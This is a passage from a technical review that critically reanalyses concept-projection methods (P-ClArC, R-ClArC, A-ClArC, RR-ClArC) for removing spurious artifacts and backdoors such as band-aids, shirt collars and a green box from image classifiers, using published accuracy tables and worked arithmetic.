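where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The heatmap came from an SVM filter direction at an early layer of VGG16, so they transferred only those parts of the reflection that this direction responded to. If the direction missed some of the reflection, the poisoned test set lacks it too, and the test cannot reveal whether a network relies on it.

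### Tinted digits and random directions

Anders and colleagues first tested P-ClArC on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which 20% of the images of one digit are tinted. They estimated the direction of the colour from images of that digit and applied the projection either to the input image or after the first convolutional layer. For the test, they tinted 0%, 50% or 100% of the images of all digits and averaged the results over ten colours, one for each digit.

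As the share of tinted images grew, both the original and corrected networks lost some accuracy, but the corrected ones did better. Their results varied widely. Anders and colleagues suggest that a direction estimated from a single digit may not fit other digits. The average may also understate the benefit for networks that relied heavily on the colour, if other networks hardly used it.

As a control, the experimenters replaced the estimated direction with a random one. This lowered accuracy considerably at every tinting level and at both layers. They conclude that the estimated directions meaningfully describe the colours, because an arbitrary projection does not help.

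The conclusion is plausible, but the amount of damage is surprising. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 2,352 numbers, so projecting along a random direction of length 1 should typically move an image by only $1/\sqrt{2352}$, or about 2%, of its distance from the clean mean. A change this small is very unlikely to confuse a digit classifier. The random vectors may have been longer than 1, which would make the formula subtract far too much. In that case, the damage would come from incorrect scaling, and the control would be little evidence about whether the choice of direction matters.

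A more informative control would be to split clean images at random into two groups and estimate a unit-length direction from the difference between the groups. Unlike a purely random vector, this direction would tend to lie where the activations vary. If the artifact direction improves results on poisoned images far more than directions from several such splits do, the improvement is specific to the artifact.

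### Artifact relevance

Artifact relevance can be measured on images with naturally occurring artifacts, without pasting anything. If $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ in a heatmap and $M$ is the set of pixels that belong to the artifact, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}.$$

The absolute values prevent evidence for and against the class from cancelling out. Even an irrelevant region usually receives some relevance, so a good result can be above zero. If a band-aid covers 10% of an image and the heatmap spreads relevance evenly, $\rho$ is 10%.

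The formula needs a mask that marks the artifact's pixels. For ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues made the masks from the same kind of heatmap they used to cut out the reflections, and included every pixel with a relevance above 0.3. These masks may miss parts of the artifact that the direction did not respond to. Some artifacts, such as the extra brightness that Dreyer and colleagues added to X-rays, have no outline. A mask for such an artifact would cover the entire image, so $\rho$ would be 100% for every network.

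Lower artifact relevance also does not prove that the network depends less on the artifact. Suppose the pixels of a band-aid have a total absolute relevance of 2 and all other pixels have a total of 4, so $\rho$ is 33%. If the correction raises the total for the other pixels to 8, $\rho$ falls to 20%, although the band-aid contributes as much to the score as before. When Bareeva and colleagues corrected one EfficientNet-B0 for the green box backdoor, artifact relevance fell from 37.0% to 24.8%, but accuracy on images with the box also fell, from 6.1% to 3.0%. The corrected network still classified 91.6% of the clean images correctly, so the drop in accuracy cannot be explained by the network predicting a single class for every image.

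Research from 2020 showed that manipulating a network can make its heatmaps look almost arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. Anders and colleagues raise this as an objection to methods that train a network to produce better heatmaps. It applies less directly to a projection, which does not optimise the heatmap, but it does show that a heatmap can misrepresent what a prediction depends on. Adding the artifact to an image and measuring the change in the prediction is a more direct test of whether the model depends on the artifact.

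### Heatmaps of the artifact direction

Heatmaps of the linear classifier that defines the CAV show what the artifact direction responds to, as in the ImageNet experiment. A pattern direction has no classifier, so the user can start layer-wise relevance propagation from the inner product $v^\top a$ instead.

For the tinted digits, Anders and colleagues added up the relevance in each colour channel. A white digit has high values in all three channels, and tinting it blue lowers the red and green values. The direction for the blue tint responded mainly to the red and green channels, so it represented the colour rather than the shape of the digit. This approach needs no mask and works for an artifact without an outline.

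Such heatmaps are useful for spotting a poor direction. In Dreyer and colleagues' blond-hair classifier, directions from ridge regression and an SVM responded to both shirt collars and unrelated features, while the pattern direction picked out the collars most precisely.

Heatmaps are poor evidence that a direction is good. In VGG16 networks for skin lesions, X-rays and ImageNet photographs, all three kinds of direction gave similar heatmaps that highlighted the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues then compared each direction with the average activation change caused by adding the artifact. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for pattern directions and below 0.6 for directions from regression methods and SVMs. Users who can create pairs of images with and without the artifact should therefore also measure how well the direction aligns with this change.

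### Why adding the direction to activations is partly circular

Some artifacts, such as a shirt collar, are hard to add convincingly to a photograph. Anders and colleagues therefore also tested P-ClArC by adding the CAV to the activations. If an experimenter adds $c$ times the direction $v$ to an activation, the projection gives

$$h(a + cv) = a + cv - v\,(v^\top a + c - v^\top z) = h(a).$$

The projection removes the added vector completely for any $c$ and any unit vector $v$, even if $v$ has nothing to do with the artifact. The recovery therefore shows that the formula works, but not that the correction would remove a real collar. Tinting an image is a stricter test because the feature extractor determines how the activation changes, and the projection removes only the part of that change along $v$.

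The effect on the uncorrected network is more informative because it shows whether the network uses the direction $v$ as evidence for the artifact's class. But $v$ could also represent a legitimate feature of the class, so Anders and colleagues combine the test with heatmaps of $v$.

Their version of the test has a further complication. They describe the poisoned activation as a mixture of half the original activation and half the CAV. The projection turns this into

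$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - vv^\top a) + vv^\top z,$$

so the position along $v$ is correct, but everything perpendicular to it is only half as large as before. This may explain why the corrected digit classifiers also lost accuracy when the experimenters added the CAV, whereas simple addition would have left their predictions unchanged. They still did much better than the uncorrected networks.

### Band-aids in ISIC2019

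Anders and colleagues applied this test to a VGG16 with publicly available ImageNet weights, which they had fine-tuned on ISIC2019 for 100 epochs. The network's accuracy was 82.15% on the 10% of images they held out. They estimated a direction for the coloured band-aids at layers 0, 4 and 10 and measured the average probability the network gave to the true class and to "melanocytic nevus", the class with the band-aids. With the activations unchanged, these averages were 0.97 and 0.51.

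| Layer | True class, CAV added | True class, then P-ClArC | Nevus, CAV added | Nevus, then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layer 0, P-ClArC restored most of the original probabilities even though the direction there did not represent band-aids, which illustrates the circularity. At layers 4 and 10, the vector moved predictions strongly towards "nevus", so the network does use these directions as evidence for the class. The best reason to prefer layer 10 is that its heatmaps highlighted the band-aids, but Anders and colleagues show these heatmaps for only three images.

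The exact numbers call for some caution because the reported averages can't all come from the same images with equal weights. If about half of the images are nevi and the average probability of "nevus" is 0.94, the average probability of the true class over the same images must be at least 0.45, but the reported values are 0.30 and 0.11. Perhaps the averages for the true class leave out the nevi.

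The experimenters also calculated these probabilities on the whole training set. The network was far more confident on these images than its test accuracy justified, which may have made its predictions unusually resistant to the side effects of the projection. The 10% of images they had held back would have given a fairer test.

The experiment does not test the error that matters most in a clinic, which is the network classifying a malignant lesion as benign because of a band-aid. ISIC2019 has no malignant lesions with band-aids, but an experimenter could paste band-aids into images of malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, and compare the network's predictions before and after the correction.

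### Shirt collars in Adience

The shirt collar experiment used Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces that its creators divided into five parts. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG16 on four parts to classify faces as male or female and tested it on the fifth, where it reached 94.02% accuracy.

At layer 10, adding the CAV raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC then lowered it to 0.40, below the original value. Anders and colleagues suggest that the network relied strongly on collars, or that the direction also contained other features common in men, such as uncovered ears. Halving the rest of the activation may also have contributed. At layer 0, where the direction did not represent collars, adding the CAV lowered the probability of "male" to 0.32.

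The researchers also applied P-ClArC to the unaltered test photographs and counted how many predictions changed. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions that became right and of right predictions that became wrong.

| Layer | Men, wrong to right | Men, right to wrong | Women, wrong to right | Women, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
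| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The correction fixed a larger percentage of the wrong predictions than it spoiled of the correct ones, but there were many more correct predictions to begin with. Among 5,000 men and 5,000 women, with 6% of each group misclassified at first, the correction at layer 10 would fix about 25 errors for men and cause 19 new ones. For women, it would fix 9 and cause 42. Overall accuracy would fall by about 0.3 percentage points because the added errors for women would outnumber the small reduction for men. Anders and colleagues also found that overall accuracy fell.

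We would expect accuracy to fall for men if the network could no longer use collars to identify them, but in this example it fell only for women, even though the correction was meant to stop the network from mistaking women with collars for men. Many of the predictions that changed for women had been uncertain before the correction, such as those for photographs of small children. The percentages combine people with and without collars, so they can't show whether the correction helped women who wear them. A direct test would compare the network's accuracy for women with collars before and after the projection, and check separately that accuracy had not fallen for women without them.

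## Projecting only when the artifact is detected

P-ClArC altered every face in the shirt collar experiment, whether or not the photograph showed a collar. R-ClArC first selects which artifacts to suppress in each image. If it selects none, the network processes the image as it did before the correction.

A condition is a function $r$ that takes an image $x$ and returns the set of artifacts to suppress, which may be empty. Bareeva and colleagues define the corrected activation as

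$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} h(a;\, r(x)) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ contains at least one artifact,} \\ a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h(a;\, r(x))$ is the joint projection for several artifacts, calculated with only the selected directions. The reference point depends on the selection too, because it is the mean activation of example images that contain none of the selected artifacts. Three artifacts allow seven selections and ten allow 1,023, so a user with many artifacts may prefer to calculate each reference point when it is first needed.

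### Conditions and what they need

Bareeva and colleagues list five kinds of condition, from the coarsest to the most specific:

| Condition | The correction starts if | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | the network predicts a class associated with the artifact | a list of the associated classes |
| Artifact presence | a detector finds the artifact | labelled images to train the detector |
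| Artifact relevance | the artifact contributed to the prediction | a heatmap or relevance scores for each image |
| Prediction strategy | the network classified the image in a way that a person has marked as undesirable | clusters of typical strategies, reviewed in advance |
| Expert decision | a specialist asks for it | someone with time to examine each image |

They tested the first two and a combination, which suppresses an artifact only if the detector finds it and the network also predicts an associated class. They proposed the other three but did not test them.

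The class condition relies on artifacts doing most of their harm by pushing predictions towards the class they occur with. If the network predicts melanoma for a lesion beside a band-aid, the band-aid has not prevented the right answer, and no correction is necessary. This condition is easy to set up but imprecise. About half of the images in ISIC2019 are melanocytic nevi, the class band-aids occur with, so a class condition for band-aids triggers projection for roughly half of all images, although few of them contain a band-aid.

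The artifact condition is more selective, but it depends on a detector. Bareeva and colleagues detected each artifact with a linear SVM trained on the activations of the layer where they project, and still used the pattern directions for the projection.

A relevance condition could also skip images in which the artifact is visible but the network ignores it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) describes a score that could serve this purpose. It replaces activations with each hidden neuron's relevance to one class, and measures how far the resulting vector lies along an artifact direction estimated from such vectors. Because relevance is class-specific, the score can treat stripes as an artifact when the network predicts "horse" and as a valid feature when it predicts "zebra".

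PCX (prototypical concept-based explanations) is one candidate tool for the strategy condition. It groups the samples of a class by which hidden neurons were relevant to their predictions. Pahde and colleagues tried it on a network for heart recordings after adding static noise to half of the recordings of one class. One of the resulting groups relied on the noise and covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share as in the training data. In a vision transformer for endoscopy images, however, the groups reflected medically valid features, so a condition based on them would not have detected the artifact.

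The conditions also differ in how much computation they need. A class condition needs a finished prediction, so the network runs once and, if the condition holds, the head runs again on the projected activation. The feature extractor need not run again if the user has kept its output. In ResNet18 with a projection after the last convolutional layer, the head is only an averaging step and one linear layer, so the second pass adds almost no computation. With a detector that uses the same layer's activations, the head runs only once because the detector's result is available beforehand. Relevance scores require a backward pass through at least part of the network for every image.

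### A condition in the band-aid example

The two-neuron example shows what a condition can and cannot prevent. The artifact direction is again $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reference value is 2, and a positive score means "benign". Suppose a detector reports a band-aid whenever the position along $v$ is above 4. The table adds a benign lesion photographed with a band-aid, at $(4.4, 4.2)$. This is the clean benign lesion at $(2.6, 1.8)$ moved three units along $v$.

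| Image | Position along $v$ | Uncorrected score | P-ClArC | Class condition ("benign") | Artifact condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, clean | 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Malignant, clean | 1 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Malignant, band-aid | 5 | 2.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Benign, band-aid | 6 | 3.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

All three corrections fix the dangerous error in the third row. P-ClArC and the class condition also spoil the prediction for the clean benign lesion, while the artifact condition leaves it unchanged. All three misclassify the benign lesion with the band-aid, even though the direction is exactly right and the detector makes no mistakes. Benign lesions in this example naturally lie further along $v$ than malignant ones, and the projection removes this difference together with the band-aid.

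More generally, if the artifact shifts activations exactly along $v$, the projection maps an image with the artifact to the same activation as its clean version. If P-ClArC misclassifies a clean image, R-ClArC will therefore misclassify the same image with the artifact on it. Adding a condition limits how many images the projection affects but doesn't improve the projection itself. Low P-ClArC accuracy on clean images is thus a useful warning that R-ClArC may misclassify the images it corrects.

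### The three-dimensional data

In the artificial three-dimensional data, P-ClArC moves the centre of class 2 from $(6, 1, 1)$ to about $(5.8, 8, -0.7)$, which gives it the same second coordinate as class 1. A correct condition leaves the centre in place. Bareeva and colleagues tried the class condition and the artifact condition on these data, and both preserved accuracy.

The harm from a false detection depends on the artifact's direction, which is $(1, 0, 8)$ for the first artifact and $(1, -7, 8)$ for the second. Falsely detecting the first artifact moves the centre of class 2 only to $(5.8, 1, -0.7)$. Falsely detecting the second moves it to $(5.4, 4.9, -3.4)$, more than halfway towards class 1 in the second coordinate. This mistake is much more harmful because the second artifact changes a coordinate that also separates the classes.

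No class 2 point in these data has an artifact, so the experiment can show that a condition prevents damage but not that it corrects an error. Adding the second artifact to the centre of class 2 gives $(7, -6, 9)$. A perfect detector would find the artifact, and the projection would then move the point to $(5.4, 4.9, -3.4)$, the same place as after the false detection.

### Clean and poisoned skin lesions

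In the main experiments, Bareeva and colleagues applied the projection after the last convolutional layer of VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. On ISIC2019, with their class condition, the projection suppressed band-aids and skin markers if the network predicted melanocytic nevus, and skin markers and reflections if it predicted benign keratosis. P-ClArC always suppressed all three artifacts. The first table shows accuracy and macro F1 on clean images, in percent.

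| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 79.4 | 61.0 / 21.5 | 83.3 / 79.1 | 83.0 / 79.0 | 83.0 / 79.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 73.2 | 63.8 / 30.9 | 78.2 / 72.4 | 79.2 / 72.4 | 79.2 / 73.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 51.5 / 8.5 | 78.6 / 71.6 | 83.5 / 79.8 | 84.4 / 81.2 |

P-ClArC severely damaged all three networks. Based on the single-class check, it apparently made EfficientNet-B0 give the same answer for every lesion. The conditions undid most of this damage, and using both kept each network within a point of its original accuracy.

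This is good evidence that conditions protect clean images, but it doesn't show that the correction still works when an artifact is present, because a detector that never found an artifact would also preserve clean accuracy perfectly. Artifact relevance, one sign of whether the correction works, fell only a little on images with real artifacts. For ResNet18 it was 9.1% without correction, 8.2% with P-ClArC and 8.6% with both conditions. For VGG16 the values were 18.3%, 15.1% and 17.2%, so the combined condition kept only about a third of P-ClArC's reduction.

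The second table shows the same two scores after Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1 / 50.2 | 45.1 / 14.4 | 59.5 / 52.4 | 46.2 / 43.8 | 50.3 / 50.2 |
| VGG16 | 20.1 / 17.7 | 56.8 / 24.3 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 27.6 / 15.4 | 27.4 / 20.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 / 57.1 | 51.7 / 8.5 | 65.7 / 53.0 | 59.8 / 45.1 | 63.0 / 56.3 |

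The results here are too mixed to support Bareeva and colleagues' conclusion that R-ClArC consistently outperforms the uncorrected networks. Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases but fell from 50.1% to 46.2% in the artifact condition on ResNet18. Accuracy and macro F1 both rose in only three cases: the class condition on ResNet18 and VGG16, and both conditions together on VGG16. On EfficientNet-B0, all three conditions raised accuracy but lowered macro F1, so the gains came mostly from the common classes.

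P-ClArC had the highest accuracy on VGG16, at 56.8% compared with 27.4% for both conditions. Correcting every image should have an advantage when every image contains the artifact. However, P-ClArC's macro F1 was lower than the class condition's, which suggests that it also favoured the common classes. The class condition was the most reliable on these images, improving accuracy in all three networks by 8 to 28 points.

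### Images with real artifacts

Bareeva and colleagues also report accuracy on the ISIC2019 test images that naturally contain one of the artifacts. They do not say how many such images there are, but all 15 percentages are multiples of 1/56, so the set probably has 56 images. The table converts the percentages into correct predictions out of 56.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
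|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 45 |
| VGG16 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 46 | 47 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 47 | 34 | 33 | 34 | 33 |

The differences for ResNet18 and VGG16 are too small to mean anything. For EfficientNet-B0, the number of correct predictions drops by 13 or 14 with every kind of correction. Some drop would be desirable, since the artifacts help the network classify these images. But P-ClArC and the artifact condition have the same accuracy (60.7%) and the same macro F1 (18.9%), and a network that predicted the same class for all 56 images would get these scores if the images came from four classes. That class is almost certainly "nevus", as it was for the clean images.

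With the combined condition, EfficientNet-B0 seems to classify nearly every lesion with a real artifact as a common mole. If a band-aid made the network mistake a melanoma for a mole, the projection would probably return the same answer. The published results look good, with 84.4% accuracy on clean images and lower artifact relevance than P-ClArC, but accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal this problem because the condition rarely triggers for them.

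### The green box backdoor

FunnyBirds offers a clearer test because its green box makes an uncorrected network fail visibly. The box appears on class 0 birds, and the network has learned to predict class 1 when the box is present. The class condition triggers when the network predicts class 1. Each cell shows accuracy in percent on clean birds and on birds with the box.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
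|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

On ResNet18, R-ClArC raises accuracy on birds with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowers clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. This looks almost perfect, but some arithmetic that the paper does not include suggests that the method works less well than it first appears.

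The test set contains 100 birds of each class. All the percentages fit if 33 birds, all from class 0, have the box and the clean set is the other 67 birds of class 0 and the 100 of class 1. The macro F1 scores also fit this split. For example, an accuracy of 97.0% is 32 correct answers out of 33. This gives class 0 an F1 score of 98.5%, and averaging it with a zero for class 1 gives the published macro F1 score of 49.2%.

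A network that always predicts class 0 would then get $67/167 = 40.1\%$ of the clean birds right, with a macro F1 of 28.6%, and all of the birds with the box. P-ClArC gets exactly these scores on ResNet18. Bareeva and colleagues note that the projection often turns class 1 predictions into class 0, but the scores suggest that it always does. P-ClArC's 100% accuracy on birds with the box is therefore no evidence that it suppresses the box.

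The same doubt applies to the artifact condition. If the projection always leads to class 0, R-ClArC amounts to answering class 0 whenever it detects a green box. This scores well because every test bird with a box belongs to class 0. To test whether the network can still recognise a bird behind the artifact, an experimenter would have to add the box to birds of class 1 as well, which FunnyBirds makes easy.

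On VGG16, P-ClArC failed in the opposite way. Its clean accuracy was 59.9%, which equals $100/167$, its macro F1 was 37.5%, and it misclassified every bird with the box. All three scores match those of a network that always predicts class 1, as if every image contained the box. Bareeva and colleagues do not explain this result, which is surprising because they took their clean example images for the artifact from class 0. The direction's alignment was also fairly high, at 0.779.

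A class condition can hide such a failure completely. It applies the projection only to images that the network first assigns to class 1, and the network then assigns them to class 1 again, so no prediction changes. This explains why the class condition and the combined condition on VGG16 have exactly the same accuracy and macro F1 as the uncorrected network. The conditions restore clean accuracy but leave the backdoor intact. Artifact relevance still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, so a heatmap score can halve without any apparent change in the predictions.

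With the artifact condition, VGG16 did slightly worse than with no correction, because the condition also triggered projection for birds that the network had assigned to class 0. In EfficientNet-B0, the direction was better aligned (0.859), but no method raised accuracy on birds with the box above the original 6.1%. The backdoor therefore remained in two of the three networks under every correction. For the third, the test cannot show whether the backdoor was suppressed or the network gave the same answer for every image.

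### Ten background objects at once

The other FunnyBirds dataset has ten classes, and its ten background objects are all associated with class 0. Here the class condition triggers when the network predicts class 0, and an artifact condition can select any combination of the ten objects.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
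| ResNet18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

Suppressing ten directions at once with P-ClArC ruined all three classifiers. The scores fit a test set of 66 class 0 birds with objects and 934 clean birds, 34 from class 0 and 100 from each other class. On the clean birds, ResNet18 matches a network that always answers class 0 ($34/934 = 3.6\%$, macro F1 0.7%), and EfficientNet-B0 matches one that always answers a single other class ($100/934 = 10.7\%$, macro F1 1.9%). VGG16 almost always answers class 0 but gets a few birds from other classes right.

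The class condition left the scores of ResNet18 and VGG16 unchanged, for the same reason as in the green box test. It applied the projection only to birds that the network had already assigned to class 0, and their predicted class stayed the same. In EfficientNet-B0, the projection changed the predicted class of these birds, so the corrected network apparently never classified a class 0 bird correctly when the image contained objects, and rarely did when it didn't. Clean accuracy fell by only three points because 34 of the 934 clean birds belong to class 0.

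Bareeva and colleagues emphasise that the combined condition best preserved clean accuracy across all architectures, and it had or tied for the highest value in every row. The experiment does not show whether any condition removed the networks' reliance on the objects. Testing that would require images of birds from other classes with the objects behind them. A poor correction can look good in this experiment if it rarely changes a prediction. Even a good correction could only lose accuracy on the birds with objects, because the networks already classified almost all of them correctly.

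### Missed and false detections

If the detector misses a band-aid, the original error remains, and if it falsely detects one, the projection may damage a correct prediction. Bareeva and colleagues name inaccurate artifact conditions as one of the main limitations of R-ClArC.

Their detectors did fairly well on held-out examples, with these accuracies in percent:

| Network | Green box | Ten objects (range) | Reflection | Band-aid | Skin marker |
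|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.1 | 94.0–97.5 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | 90.4 | 88.6–95.7 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.1 | 91.8–94.4 | 91.8 | 95.9 | 100.0 |

Accuracy combines false detections and missed artifacts, and it depends on how common the artifact is among the examples. Bareeva and colleagues allowed up to five times as many examples of one kind as of the other. With five clean images for each one with the artifact, a detector that never reported the artifact would score 83%, and one that scored 90% could miss as many as 60% of the artifacts. The hold-out sets may also have been small, since the three accuracies for reflections match 60, 57 and 56 correct answers out of 61.

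A detector that is accurate on real examples of an artifact may be less accurate on other forms of it. Every poisoned skin image had an added reflection, so a perfect detector would have triggered the correction on all of them. VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with P-ClArC and 27.6% with the artifact condition. If the detected images gained as much on average as they did under P-ClArC, the detector found only about $(27.6 - 20.1)/(56.8 - 20.1) = 20\%$ of the reflections. The same calculation with artifact relevance, which was 46.3%, 21.1% and 38.6%, gives 31%. Both figures are rough because P-ClArC also suppressed two other artifacts, but they are far lower than one would expect from the detector's 93.4% accuracy on held-out images. The added reflections may have been fainter than real ones, or different in some other way that affected detection.

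False detections become the larger problem when the artifact is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lesion images contain a band-aid and the other 9,900 are clean, and the detector classifies 95% of each group correctly. It flags 95 images with band-aids and 495 clean ones, so 84% of the projected images are clean. False detections also accumulate across detectors. If ten detectors each have a 6% chance of flagging a clean image, and their errors are independent, only 54% of clean images are flagged by none of them.

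A detector is most likely to wrongly flag clean images that resemble the artifact, such as those with pale skin or white patches when the artifact is a reflection. These images also tend to lie far along the artifact direction, so the projection moves them furthest.

Pahde and colleagues measured how well SVM directions rank unseen images by the presence of an artifact, using the area under the ROC curve and average precision, which is more sensitive to false positives when the artifact is rare. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 for endoscopy images, the direction for an added timestamp had an area of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. In the fourth convolutional layer, the area was about the same (0.97), but the average precision was 0.85. A user can therefore detect the artifact in one layer and project in another. If the detection layer comes before the projection layer,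 this doesn't require a second pass through the network.

The detector's threshold should reflect how much harm each error can do. Missing a band-aid beside a melanoma can lead to a missed cancer, while a false detection may do no harm if the projection barely affects clean images. No threshold is safe when the projection is as destructive as those in EfficientNet-B0, because a correct detection can then be as harmful as a false one. Combining the two conditions leads to fewer false corrections, but it never suppresses an artifact the detector missed.

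### Later tests

Pahde and colleagues tested R-ClArC again in 2025 under the name "reactive P-ClArC". In each of three datasets, they added an artifact to some images of a single class, then trained a ResNet50 on the dataset. In ISIC2019, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images. In HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, they put timestamps on 10% of the images with disease. In a subset of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they brightened 10% of the images of patients with enlarged hearts. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean test images and on test images with the artifact added to all classes.

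| Dataset | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, P-ClArC | Clean, R-ClArC | With artifact, uncorrected | With artifact, R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 87 | 82 | 87 | 28 | 60 |
| HyperKvasir | 97 | 83 | 97 | 60 | 92 |
| CheXpert | 81 | 72 | 81 | 42 | 76 |

These results are considerably better than those of 2024. R-ClArC recovered 32 to 34 points on the images with the artifact and lost nothing on the clean ones. Its artifact relevance was close to that of P-ClArC (42% vs. 44% in ISIC2019, and 19% vs. 18% in HyperKvasir), as we would expect if the condition triggered for nearly every image with the artifact.

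The black circle in ISIC2019 still lowered the corrected network's accuracy by 27 points. Always answering "nevus" would score about 50% on that dataset, so the network's 60% accuracy alone cannot rule out the kind of collapse seen in the earlier experiments. The artifacts in this test were also probably easier to detect than real band-aids, since a program added them to the training and test images in the same way.

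Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper also co-wrote the one that introduced R-ClArC. Delzer and Bender did not include the method in their 2026 comparison, and researchers outside the original group do not seem to have published any tests of it.

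## Choosing between projection and retraining

A projection leaves the head's weights unchanged, so the head has to classify activations that lack some of the information it learned to use. R-ClArC reduces how often this happens. Training the head further can make up for the lost information, and A-ClArC and RR-ClArC both do this with the same artifact direction $v$ as P-ClArC.

### A-ClArC

A-ClArC moves every training activation to the average position of images with the artifact, so the artifact no longer indicates one class. The user then fine-tunes the layers after the projection on these activations, usually for a few epochs at a low learning rate.

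Fine-tuning with every activation at the same position $k$ along $v$ can leave the network partly dependent on the artifact. With a linear head, the score contains the term $k\,(w^\top v)$, which is the same for all training images. This term is interchangeable with the head's constant $b$, so reducing $w^\top v$ would do little to lower the training loss. If the user removes the projection after training, the position along $v$ varies again and still affects the score. Keeping the projection in the network avoids this, but A-ClArC then differs from P-ClArC only in its reference value and fine-tuned head.

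### RR-ClArC

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and changes the training objective. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a) \cdot v\right)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues defined. For a linear head it equals $w^\top v$, so the penalty in the band-aid example is $1.1^2 = 1.21$ before correction. Folding the projection into the head reduces the penalty to zero in one step but leaves the other weights unchanged. RR-ClArC reduces the penalty gradually, while the classification loss adjusts the remaining weights to recover accuracy. If useful information exists only along $v$, both methods lose it.

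In a network with several classes, Dreyer and colleagues combine the class scores with a vector $m$ before taking the gradient:

$$L_{RR} = \left(\nabla_a \bigl[m \cdot \tilde{f}(a)\bigr] \cdot v\right)^2.$$

If every entry of $m$ is 1 and the artifact raises one score at a rate of 2 while lowering another at the same rate, the two effects cancel and the penalty is zero. Choosing each entry at random as 1 or −1 for every image prevents this, because the penalty then averages $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. To correct a single class, the user sets its entry to 1 and all others to 0.

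The user must also choose $\lambda$. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on images with the artifact rises with $\lambda$ up to a turning point and then falls. There is no obvious default, because the best value on the hand X-rays was $10^8$ for VGG16 and $5 \times 10^{11}$ for EfficientNet-B0.

### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

Both methods estimate $v$ before fine-tuning, and $v$ describes the artifact only for the feature extractor that produced it. The artifact still predicts the label in the training images, so training favors any change that lets the head use it again. If the earlier layers can change, they may start to represent the artifact along another direction, which neither the projection nor the penalty affects. Delzer and Bender therefore warn that only the layers after the projection should be updated.

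Freezing does not help if the direction was inaccurate from the start, because the projection then leaves part of the artifact's shift in the activations. Fine-tuning can teach the head to rely more on that part, so a user who fine-tunes after a projection should repeat the test on poisoned images afterwards.

### Data, labels and computing time

A-ClArC and RR-ClArC need the labelled examples that P-ClArC uses, as well as training images with class labels, though not all of these images need artifact labels. Choosing $\lambda$ and the number of epochs requires validation images in which the artifact does not predict the class.

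Dreyer and colleagues measured the time per epoch on a single graphics card. A-ClArC took about as long as ordinary training. RR-ClArC needs an extra backward pass from the scores to the chosen layer, which added 20% on average for VGG16, and between 2% and 67% depending on the dataset. On ISIC2019, an epoch with VGG16 took 113 seconds, so their ten epochs take about 19 minutes. They tried 22 values of $\lambda$, which at this rate would take about seven hours.

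### Four artifacts in three architectures

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods in VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and hid a message in 8 to 12.5% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019. They also put a timestamp on half of the ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. To make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp, they added it to 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled these as tench, so this artifact is partly a backdoor. The fourth artifact, shirt collars in CelebA, occurs naturally and counts as evidence against blond hair.

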